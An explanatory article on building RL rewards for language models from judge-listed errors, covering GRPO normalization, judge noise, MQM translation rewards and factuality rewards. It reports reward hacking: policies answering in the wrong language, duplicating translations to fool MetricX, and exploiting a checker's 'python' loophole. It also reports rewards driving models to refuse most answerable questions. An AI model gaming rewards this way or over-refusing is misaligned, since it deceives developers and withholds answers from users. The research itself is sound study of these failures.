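# Rewards built from errors: explicit error lists, implicit scores and group calibration in reinforcement learning

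## How a list of errors becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of examples to copy. The model writes a text, an outside process gives the text a number (the reward), and a training algorithm makes high-reward texts more likely and low-reward texts less likely. For arithmetic or code, the outside process can be a program that compares the answer with a key or runs the code against tests. No such program exists for a translation, a biography or medical advice, because many different versions would be fine and it takes a reader to notice what is wrong with the bad ones. So developers often give the scoring to a second language model, the judge, and tell it to look for errors.

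To train on a list of errors, the algorithm needs one number per text, so the errors have to be weighed against each other. A wrong date, for example, may count more than a missing comma. With an explicit reward, the judge writes out the errors and a fixed formula weights them and adds them up. With an implicit reward, the judge does the weighing itself and returns only a score. The choice would matter little if the judge were perfect, but real judges are inconsistent, and the usual training algorithm can turn a small inconsistency into a large update.

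### The training loop

That algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The model in training, called the policy, writes a group of different responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 16 to train a model on medical and science questions. The judge scores each response, and the algorithm turns each score into an advantage, which measures how far the response scored above or below the rest of its group. The algorithm then updates the policy so that every token (a word or piece of a word) becomes more probable if its response has a positive advantage and less probable if its response has a negative one. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. To keep the changes small, the algorithm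 limits how far a single update can move a token's probability and penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the process repeats.

Comparing responses only with others to the same prompt saves money. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the expected reward, whereas an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model to predict it, typically one about as large as the policy. Comparing within a prompt also suits reward models, according to *DeepSeekMath*, because they usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

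With G responses whose rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Take four responses with rewards of 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.25.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
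| B | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.15 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

Response A gets a strong push up, D gets an equally strong push down, and the middle two have little effect. The formula discards the absolute level and spread of the rewards, so adding 0.1 to all four, or halving them all, leaves the advantages unchanged. Rewards of 0.507, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.493 also produce +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4, so four responses with nearly identical rewards push the policy as hard as four with very different ones. The only exception is an exact tie, in which every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

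### One flawed sentence, three rewards

Suppose the prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of a museum's notice. According to the notice, the museum opened in 1987, closed for repairs in June 2019, and is free on Sundays. The policy outputs "The museum opened in 1978, closes for repairs every June, and its free on Sundays." This summary has three errors: the opening year is wrong, the 2019 closure is described as annual, and "its" is missing an apostrophe.

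In the explicit design, the judge lists the three errors and labels how serious each one is, say major, major and minor. A formula then turns the labels into a reward. If the severity weights are 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, the penalty is 11, and a rule such as "one minus a twentieth of the penalty, never below zero" makes the reward 0.45. That would make the sentence response C in the table above. Anyone can check the sum, and a wrong year counts as much as five apostrophe errors in every response the judge reads.

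In the implicit design, the judge gets much the same instructions, to look for errors and consider how serious they are, but the number it returns, such as 0.4, is the reward. Nobody has to choose severity weights, but there is also no way to tell afterwards exactly what weights the judge applied.

An implicit judge may still list the errors it found. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) compared the explicit and implicit designs on generated images of people wearing new clothes, not on language. Its implicit judge returns short error labels with its scores, but the reward calculation doesn't use the labels. The two designs therefore differ in whether the reward depends on the written list. Gunjal and colleagues make the same distinction for rubrics, which are checklists of weighted criteria. Either a formula combines the judge's separate verdicts, or the judge reads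 the whole checklist and returns one rating.

A third option is to have the judge rate the general quality of the response, with no mention of errors in the instructions. Gunjal and colleagues used a version of this as a baseline, with ratings from 1 to 10 rescaled to between 0 and 1. The museum sentence could easily get a 7, since it is short, fluent and on topic, and the judge has no instruction to check the year. The general score is mainly useful for comparison. If an implicit reward trains a better policy than a general score does, telling the judge to look for errors probably helped. If the implicit reward also trains a better policy than an explicit reward does, the problem is in the list or the formula.

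### Noise, bias and scale

All of these rewards can be wrong, and the fix depends on the kind of error. The simplest kind is random variation, where the judge reads the same text twice and gives two different answers. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Benchmark builders can average out much of this variation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reran its judge ten times on 200 instances per task, and the 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. A training group has too few judgments to average this way, because it holds only a handful of responses and the judge often reads each of them once.

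Turning off random sampling in the judge's output only partly removes the variation in its scores. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had judges score travel plans for groups of people, then score rewritten plans with the same content in a different order or wording. With sampling off, Gemini-3-Flash gave an unchanged plan exactly the same score each time, but its scores still varied across rewrites, with a standard deviation of up to about 1.3 points. The variation across rewrites is more relevant to training, because responses in a training group almost never share their wording. Zheng and colleagues also found that a judge's weights drift when it chooses them on the spot. For parties of eight, drift in how much each traveller counted typically moved a plan's score by 14% of its spread across rewrites, and by 38% or more in the worst 5% of cases. An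 implicit reward also leaves the weights to the judge, so its weights on errors could vary in the same way as these weights on people.

Systematic bias is error that remains when a judgment is repeated. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small judge models score 300 responses from 0 to 100. One judge, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3% of the responses, but its scores were 23 points too high on average and their correlation with the human scores was only 0.275. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had models rank their own solutions to mathematics, code and puzzle problems, and split the ranking errors into a fluctuating part and a steady part. More judging generally shrank the fluctuating part. The steady part fell at first, then levelled off,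 and they extrapolated that it would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the error.

Judges that list errors have their own biases. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models short passages with three to seven language errors each. When the prompt gave no hint about the number of errors, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 too many on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 2.8 too few.

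A judge that reports seven phantom errors per passage can still give a usable reward. If it adds seven to every response in a group, and the formula deducts the same amount for each, subtracting the group mean cancels them and the advantages don't change. Biases do harm when they favour some responses in a group over others, for instance when the judge is more lenient towards a confident tone. The policy can then learn to write in that tone. This is reward hacking, where the reward rises but the quality it should measure does not.

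Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while false approvals that the policy can learn to trigger may stall training or ruin it. Their starkest example comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a controlled study on arithmetic tasks. Accuracy fell to 0.6% with a checker that wrongly approved answers containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Much of this evidence concerns right-or-wrong rewards, so it is less clear how well the pattern applies to error counts.

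Reward scales can also differ between prompts. A judge might spread its scores from 0.2 to 0.8 on legal questions and from 0.7 to 0.9 on summaries, and a long answer has room for more errors than a short one. The ranking within each prompt can still be correct. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation already removes simple shifts and stretches, which is a large part of the reason to divide. Ikezogwo and colleagues add a separate step, group calibration, which rescales the rewards within a group before the algorithm computes advantages.

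### What a missed error does to a group

A toy calculation gives some idea of how much trouble noise in an error list can cause. The museum sentence from earlier has three real errors. Suppose the judge finds each with probability 0.7, independently, and never invents any. For now, every error carries the same penalty.

| Errors found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.7% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 34.3% |

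The judge misses all three errors in a response in about one reading in 37. If a second response also has three errors, the chance that the judge reports the same count for both is the sum of the squares of the probabilities of reporting zero, one, two and three errors. This is roughly 0.35, so the counts differ about 65% of the time. In a group of four such responses, all four counts agree only 5% of the time. The other 95% of these groups produce nonzero advantages, so the policy learns to prefer some responses over others even though all are equally bad.

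A difference of one error can still produce large advantages. If the counts are 2, 2, 2 and 3, the response with the extra error gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each. The −1.73 is larger in magnitude than response D's advantage in the first table, where the gap in reward was wide. Lowering the penalty per error does not help, because the division makes the advantages the same whether each error deducts a hundredth of a point or ten points. The lone outlier is penalized more in larger groups, since its advantage has magnitude √(G − 1), which is 1.73 in a group of four and 3.87 in a group of sixteen.

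Real differences in quality outweigh some of this noise. Under the same assumptions, a response with two errors gets a lower error count than a response with three 58% of the time, and they tie 30% of the time. In the remaining 12%, the worse response gets the higher reward, which is a rank inversion. Severity weights make a single missed error matter more. If the judge overlooks the wrong year in the museum sentence, that response's reward rises from 0.45 to 0.70, and its advantage in the original group of four rises from −0.2 to +0.53. Response B's advantage drops from +0.2 to −0.05 even though the judge read it exactly as before, so one missed error reverses the direction of both updates.

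The assumed detection rate of 0.7 is probably generous. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), language-model reviewers caught between 9% and 50% of errors, depending on the type of error and the review procedure, with factual errors the easiest to catch. At a detection rate of 0.5, the judge misses all three errors one time in eight, and two responses with three errors each get different counts 69% of the time. The assumption that the judge never invents errors is also generous, given Yang's results. The independence assumption, however, overstates the noise in the counts. A judge that misses the same subtle error every time returns steadier counts than the toy judge does, but those counts are biased.

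Much of the damage comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes this as making nearly unanimous groups "louder". The effect is modest for right-or-wrong rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that in a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 when the split is seven to one and 0.50 when it is even, a factor of 1.51. The effect can be much larger for finer-grained rewards. The same paper trained recommendation models on the share of people who had named an item, and showed that in the worst case, an otherwise uniform group, a single vote out of 40 can earn the same advantage as a unanimous choice. One training run diverged, but dividing helped in a later setup with a control on length. An error count is fine-grained in the same way, since one minor error can be the only difference between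 the responses in a group.

A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and keeps the plain difference from the mean. Some evidence supports this when language outputs get noisy scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared both versions on open-ended prompts, with scores from a learned reward model. Dropping the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the choice made little difference. The drawback of dropping the division is that prompts with widely spread scores again have a larger effect on the policy than prompts with closely grouped scores.

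Dropping the division also changes the size of an advantage but not its sign. Zheng and colleagues derive a formula for how often the sign is right when a response is truly one standard deviation from its group's mean, assuming bell-shaped noise. If the noise is as large as the real differences between responses, the formula gives the right sign about 86% of the time for a group of eight. Roughly one such response in seven is therefore pushed in the wrong direction, and rescaling the scores afterwards cannot correct the direction.

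## Translation: rewards from marked and weighted errors

Translation researchers were adding up weighted errors for years before anyone used the total to train a model. Their method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), grew out of European research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. It was designed to measure translation quality, and weights that worked for measurement did not necessarily work as rewards.

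### Scoring a sentence by hand

The usual version of MQM comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). Professional translators read each segment, typically one sentence, alongside the rest of the document. They highlight up to five errors per segment and give each a category (such as mistranslation or grammar) and a severity. A formula then adds up the severity weights.

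| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (too garbled to mark separate errors) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

A flawless segment scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 25. To choose the weights, Freitag and colleagues fixed a minor error at 1 point and tried values from 1 to 10 for a major one. They settled on 5 because it separated translation systems well and kept their ranking much the same when they resampled the data. So they chose the weights to compare whole systems over many segments.

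For example, one system translated the English sentence "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted" into German that means roughly "All cabbages, kale, lard are transplanted." Turning chard into lard is clearly a major mistranslation, which adds 5 penalty points. Turning collards into cabbages is harder to judge, because collards are a kind of cabbage. The sentence gets 6 penalty points in total if the annotator calls this second error minor, or 10 if they call it major.

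### How well annotators agree

Disagreements like this are common even among professionals. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-English data, the harshest of six raters gave 26% more penalty points than average and the most lenient gave 29% fewer, although all six had similar workloads.

Raters agree more about how systems rank across many documents than about how they rank on a single document. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For English-Chinese, two raters' rankings had an average tau of 0.85 over all the documents they shared, but 0.29 on a single document. Riley and colleagues recommend having one rater judge every system's output for a given document, so that a strict rater is strict with all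 of them. GRPO has a similar safeguard because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward.

The marks are even less stable than the scores. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked MQM annotators to redo the same English-German documents two months later. The new marks overlapped with the old ones only 29% of the time, and they also matched in severity and category only 12% of the time. In an earlier set of MQM annotations for the same translations, annotators had marked more than six times as many errors per segment as Kocmi and colleagues' annotators did.

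Measurement can be reliable despite this much noise because it averages over many segments. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for English-German and 3,700 for Chinese-English. A training group is far too small to average out the noise in this way.

### Marking errors first, then giving a score

WMT, the annual conference that runs the best-known translation competitions, long evaluated translations in two ways. Raters in its general translation task gave each segment an overall score from 0 to 100, while its task for automatic metrics used MQM. Overall scores are cheap but noisy. MQM needs trained experts, and Kocmi and colleagues estimate that it costs up to ten times as much per segment.

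They proposed a compromise called Error Span Annotation (ESA). The annotator marks errors as major or minor, without categories, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. WMT's general task switched to ESA in 2024, using professional translators (*LLMs as Span Annotators*, 2025). In Kocmi and colleagues' trial, annotators typically needed 34 seconds per paragraph with ESA and 49 with MQM, and ESA ranked the systems as accurately as MQM did.

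ESA's overall score also avoids two problems with adding up errors. First, the sum grows with length. If a text and its translation are both written out twice, the MQM penalty doubles although the quality is the same. Second, the sum can count one misunderstanding twice. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, the German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses the verb for entering data. This mistake affects two separate words, and the annotator marked both. If both marks counted as major, the sentence would get 10 penalty points, as many as the lard sentence gets from a strict annotator. But the annotators' overall scores were 70 out of 100 for the burrata sentence and 17 for the lard one.

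Kocmi and colleagues also used the MQM weights to sum the ESA annotators' own marks. For both of the teams they hired, the annotators' overall scores correlated better with WMT's original MQM scores than these sums did (0.227 against 0.170 for one team, 0.250 against 0.236 for the other), even though the WMT scores were themselves sums of marked errors. One reason seems to be that the overall scores reflected errors the annotators hadn't marked. When the researchers replaced part of a translation with random words, ESA annotators marked the nonsense only 56% of the time but gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time.

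An ESA score resembles an implicit reward from a judge that lists errors first. But the ESA results come from people rating translations, so they don't show that a language model would weigh errors equally well or that its scores would make good rewards. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (Qian, Orăsan and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge that reported one minor and one major error, worth 1 and 5 points under its instructions, but gave a total of −2 instead of the −6 that a formula would have produced.

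### Automatic error marking

A training run needs far more annotations than people can supply. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) introduced AutoMQM, in which a language model is given a few annotated translations as examples and lists the errors in a new translation with their spans, categories and severities. Some later versions fine-tune the model on human MQM data instead. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), for example, used a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro that takes only the source and the translation as input, without a reference translation.

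These judges tend to mark more errors than people do. In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) found that GPT-4o marked 3.3 errors per segment in Chinese-English translations, while human annotators marked 1.6. Many of the extra marks were defensible, such as marking "The battery is working" as a mistranslation of a phrase meaning that the battery is in use. The number of extra marks also varies between models. *TQLite* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 models listed far more spans than other judges, which hurt their accuracy. Some systems, such as *MQM-APE* (2024), therefore filter the predicted spans before adding them up.

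Omitted words leave nothing to highlight, so ESA has a special tag for them. GPT-4o reported no omissions until Wang and colleagues put an example in the prompt.

### A reward for each token

Once a judge has marked the errors, a training algorithm can use their locations as well as the total. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so one wrong word lowers the probability of all the correct words around it. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) gives each token its own reward instead.

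Their judge was xCOMET, a trained metric that predicts error spans with severities as well as an overall score. During training, the policy translated a sentence, xCOMET marked the errors, and a table called a severity map turned each mark into a number. Every word in an error span received the number for that span's severity, and words outside the spans received the number for correct text. All tokens in a word got the same reward.

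Ramos and colleagues then adapted two standard algorithms. The simpler one, REINFORCE, raises

Σₜ Rₜ · log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the source sentence, yₜ is the token at position t and Rₜ is its reward. The sentence-level version would use one R for the whole translation. The other algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), with a separate advantage and a separate limit on the size of the update for each token. PPO produced better translations. On English-French, it raised the score on COMET22, a learned quality metric, to 87.17, against 86.24 for REINFORCE.

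Ramos and colleagues compared five severity maps on English-French. The obvious one used the standard MQM weights with a minus sign, plus a penalty of 25 for critical errors. For reference, supervised fine-tuning alone (training on example translations) scored 86.01 on COMET22.

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
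| Standard MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| New map | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Reversed new map | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

The standard weights did no better than skipping reinforcement learning. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt jumps between those weights, which can destabilize training, and attribute the new map's success to its gentler steps. Step size can't be the whole explanation, because the reversed new map also changes by a factor of two at each step and did no better than the standard weights.

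The sign of the rewards may matter too. If every token gets a positive reward, even one in a critical error, a longer translation gets more total reward, while negative rewards for every token favour stopping early. An empty translation has no marked errors, so it gets no penalty under the standard weights. Ramos and colleagues say that PPO's limit on updates helps counter the bias towards length. However, they tested the maps on only one language pair, and the maps differ in too many ways to tell which property affected the results.

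With the new map, token rewards beat sentence rewards on most automatic measures. Tower, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, scored 72.2 on COMET22 for English-German after supervised fine-tuning, 72.7 after training on xCOMET's overall score and 74.7 after training on token rewards. But on the English-French data, chrF, which measures how many character sequences a translation shares with a reference, fell sharply from 67.6 to 60.1. It fell to around 60 with every severity map, but not when the token rewards came from BLEU, another overlap measure, so something about xCOMET's token rewards seems to cause the drop.

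Human ratings were less favourable to token rewards. Two professional translators scored 200 English-German translations from 0 to 100. One gave token-level training an average of 66.9 and sentence-level training 66.8, while the other gave 56.1 and 57.6. COMET22 had scored the token version about a point higher on this test set. In a second comparison, which used Tower and included much longer texts, the token version averaged 82.6 and led by 2.3 points, with the clearest gains on long inputs. This makes sense, since a single score gives less information about where the errors are in a long text.

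The experiment also roughly compares implicit and explicit rewards on language. Ramos and colleagues trained some models on xCOMET's overall score and others on a weighted average of its marked errors, with one reward per sentence in both cases. For NLLB, the translation model they tested most, the two results were within about 0.1 points on COMET22 on every test set. For Tower and Gemma, training on the overall score gave results 0.3 to 0.4 points higher. The comparison is imperfect because xCOMET is a trained metric that is not instructed to weigh errors. Still, the weighted average should have done better if listing the errors had been enough to improve the reward, so the benefit seems to have come from knowing where the errors were.

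Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning from Others' Mistakes* that even the location of an error can be misleading. Suppose a translation wrongly says "a blessing in disguise", and the model writes "disguise" as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". The mistake is choosing "dis". Once the model has done so, "guise" is the sensible next token, but a uniform penalty on the span discourages both. Zhang and colleagues trained directly on human MQM annotations, without reinforcement learning. Their method lowers the probability of each marked span as a whole, so the model can learn which tokens to change. The method also ignores the correct text after the first error. On English-German, it beat both ordinary fine-tuning and a preference-based method that used the same data.

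### TranslateGemma

Google used error spans at a larger scale in TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models that *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) introduced in January 2026. Google first fine-tuned its general-purpose Gemma 3 models on example translations and then trained them with five reward models:

- MetricX, a learned metric that predicts an MQM score from 0 (best) to 25 without listing any errors
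- AutoMQM, fine-tuned on human MQM data, which marks error spans
- a naturalness judge, which marks spans that don't sound like a native speaker
- chrF, which compares the output with a reference translation
- a general reward model for skills such as reasoning and following instructions

The rewards for whole translations apply equally to every token. AutoMQM and the naturalness judge add token-level advantages, and the algorithm then normalizes the combined advantages across the training batch.

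This simplified example leaves out three of the reward models. Google converts a MetricX score into a reward by subtracting it from 5, so a translation with a score of 3 earns +2 on every token. If AutoMQM marks one major error and each token in that span loses 5 points, those tokens end up at −3 and the rest stay at +2. The marked words are penalized, but the rest of a mostly good translation is still rewarded. These values are then normalized together with those from the rest of the batch.

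Google used the standard MQM weights here, even though they had failed in Ramos and colleagues' experiment. The other rewards and the normalization may have made them usable, but the technical report includes no test of this. It also includes no training run without AutoMQM, so we can't tell how much the error spans contributed. Even the overall effect of reinforcement learning is unclear, because the published results compare the finished models with Gemma 3 and so also include the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

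Together, the two stages improved the automatic scores. Over 55 language pairs, the average MetricX score, where lower is better, fell from 4.04 to 3.09 for the model with 27 billion parameters, from 4.86 to 3.60 for the 12-billion model and from 6.97 to 5.32 for the 4-billion model. However, MetricX was also one of the rewards, and Google had used it to select training examples. The COMET22 score, which was not a reward, also improved, from 83.1 to 84.4 for the largest model.

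Human evaluation is a better check. Professional translators scored ten language pairs with MQM, and the same rater judged every system's output for a given document, as Riley and colleagues recommend. The results for the two 27-billion-parameter models follow, with lower scores again better.

| Language pair | Gemma 3 | TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|
| English-Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English-Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 |
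| English-Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| English-Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Czech-Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| English-Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| English-Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Czech-German | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| English-German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Japanese-English | 11.6 | 13.4 |

Seven pairs improved, the two with German as the target stayed about level, and Japanese-English got worse. English-German stayed level even though its MetricX score had improved from 1.63 to 1.19, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on MetricX, although that score came from different texts. Japanese-English got worse because of mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less frequent. An MQM judge is supposed to mark wrong names, and the technical report does not explain why the training failed to prevent them.

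TranslateGemma appears to be the most recent translation system trained on predicted error spans. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, uses the older reward of overlap with a reference translation. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses error categories as a reward, but to train a model that assesses translations, rewarding it for naming the same error types as human annotators.

### Exploiting a learned score

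*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that using MetricX as the only reward can train a model to answer in the wrong language. To improve translation into languages with few example translations, they trained LLaMAX3-8B, a model that supports about 100 languages, using GRPO with groups of eight, and gave MetricX only the source and the output. The model answered in the wrong language 8% of the time before training and 92% of the time afterwards.

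The policy had exploited a weakness in MetricX, which measures whether the meaning matches but is barely affected by the output language. In one example where the task was to translate into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 on a scale from −25 to 0. A Chinese translation with an invented extra clause scored even better, at −2.05. xCOMET gave the Korean translation 97.9 out of 100, so even a metric that predicts error spans can miss an error this obvious.

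In a preliminary experiment, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to exploit MetricX by writing every translation twice. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and it receives all the texts joined together as one input. The second copy therefore served as a reference, which the first matched very well.

Liu and colleagues fixed the reward by adding two checks. A language identifier sets the reward to −25 if the output is in the wrong language. A second program matches words in the source with words in the translation and lowers the reward for missing or invented content. Each check had a visible effect on the outputs.

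| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 |

With the language check alone, the policy padded its translations, another flaw that the learned metric didn't detect. For translations from the seven main test languages, the xCOMET score (with wrong-language outputs set to the minimum) rose from 65.7 to 70.8, while spBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference, fell from 15.7 to 12.4. Adding the word-matching check raised spBLEU to 18.1 and left xCOMET almost as high, at 70.3.

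Under GRPO, the harsh language penalty can shrink the advantage gaps between the other translations in a group, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven translations get rewards of around 9 and the eighth gets −25 for being in the wrong language. The standard deviation is then about 11, so a 2-point difference between two of the good translations becomes an advantage gap of less than 0.2. The policy learns mostly which language to use from that group, and very little about which translation is best.

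Human annotators preferred the model trained with the repaired reward to the original in 42% of Azerbaijani-Portuguese comparisons and 51% of English-Kannada ones. They preferred the original in 24% and 10%, respectively. TranslateGemma's training also included MetricX, but chrF probably gave it some protection, since a Korean answer shares almost no characters with a Chinese reference. Liu and colleagues had no references, and they did not test a judge that lists translation errors. MQM has categories for untranslated text and additions, so such a judge could in principle catch both tricks, provided it detected them every time they occurred.

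## Factual answers: counting false claims without rewarding silence

A translation's source largely fixes its length and content, but a request for a politician's biography leaves both to the model. Each additional claim could be false, so a reward that only penalizes false claims can train the model to say less.

### From an answer to a count

Factuality rewards mostly reuse tools that researchers built to evaluate finished models. One of these, VeriScore, first uses a language model to split the answer into claims, short statements that a reader could check one at a time. The sentence "Born in Bergen in 1951, she trained as a nurse" contains three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and her training. A search engine then retrieves evidence on each claim, and a second model, the verifier, labels the claim as supported or unsupported by that evidence. A formula converts the number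 of claims with each label into an explicit reward.

Every step before the formula adds noise. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured much of this noise in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, while trying to reproduce five methods for making models more factual. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, the two lists of claims were identical less than half the time. Some splitters also list the same claim more than once. Expert annotators in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) rated the claims from FActScore, an older tool, as complete but almost never unique. One wrong date can then count as several errors, as one misunderstood verb did in the burrata translation. A splitter can also reword a false claim into a true one, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out, and the answer then gets credit for a fact it doesn't contain.

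Retrieval matters because a true claim gets the same label as a false one when retrieval finds no evidence for it. Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision, the share of claims the evidence supports, fell by about twenty points for the methods that produce long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

The verifier also makes mistakes, mostly by rejecting claims it should accept. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted, but only 65% of those it had rejected. With verdicts this noisy, splitting claims into parts may not be worthwhile. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when each part of a claim has its own matching evidence, but can make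 no difference or do harm when the evidence is coarse and the labels are noisy.

### The incentive to say less

Even a perfect verifier would not solve the problem of length. Suppose answer A makes 20 claims, 2 of them false, and answer B makes 4 claims, all true. Unless the two errors are serious, A is probably more useful.

| Reward | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the number of false claims | −2 | 0 |
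| Minus the share of false claims | −0.1 | 0 |
| 1 if no claim is false, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True claims minus false claims | 16 | 4 |
| True claims minus 7 × false claims | 4 | 4 |
| True claims minus 10 × false claims | −2 | 4 |

An error count, an error rate and an all-or-nothing rule all give B the higher reward. An answer consisting of a single true claim would score as well as B on all three. The all-or-nothing rule especially penalizes long answers. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, an answer with 4 claims passes 66% of the time and an answer with 20 claims passes 12% of the time.

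The last three rows use the formula "true claims minus k times false claims", which gives A a reward of 18 − 2k and B a reward of 4. A scores higher whenever k is below 7, because it has 14 more true claims than B and only 2 more false ones. More generally, adding a claim that is true with probability p changes the expected reward by p − k(1 − p), which is positive when p is above k/(k + 1). Adding a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 50% likely to be true when k = 1, or more than 87.5% likely when k = 7. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of A's true claims, A's reward becomes 17 − 3k, and A stays ahead only when k is below about 4.3.

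The same arithmetic applies to refusing to answer a short question. A method called KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability p of being correct scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 96% of questions. These runs either used the settings in the released code or skipped an initial stage of supervised training. In a run that kept that stage and used the published settings, the model refused only about 0.2% of the time.

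KnowRL's released model refused 93% of 500 factual questions, compared with 10% for the model it started from. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the metric excludes refusals.

GRPO can strengthen this tendency. *KARL* (2026) describes training with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions dominated what the model learned about abstaining. In such a group, every abstention has a positive advantage, even if the model could have answered correctly in a few more tries. The policy abstained too much early in training and did not recover.

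### Separate rewards for separate errors

One way to counter the incentive is to treat missing information as an error too. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, before language-model judges became common. Their policy, T5-large, was a small model by today's standards and answered questions using supplied passages. Human workers marked three types of error: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable facts, and incomplete answers. Wu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each type.

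The factuality model gave each sentence +1 if it found no error and −1 if it found one. The relevance model did the same for parts of sentences, and the completeness model scored the whole answer. The weights were 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for each of the others. The factuality reward is in effect "true minus false" with k = 1, counted in sentences, so it also rewards padding. Removing the relevance model made the outputs 76% longer, as the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. Without the completeness model, the answers stayed concise and factual but left out relevant information.

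For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained another policy on a single score for overall human preference. According to the factuality model itself, 81.6% of sentences had no factual error after training on the three rewards, compared with 78.1% after training on the preference score and 74.9% before reinforcement learning. People rated the three-reward policy's answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied.

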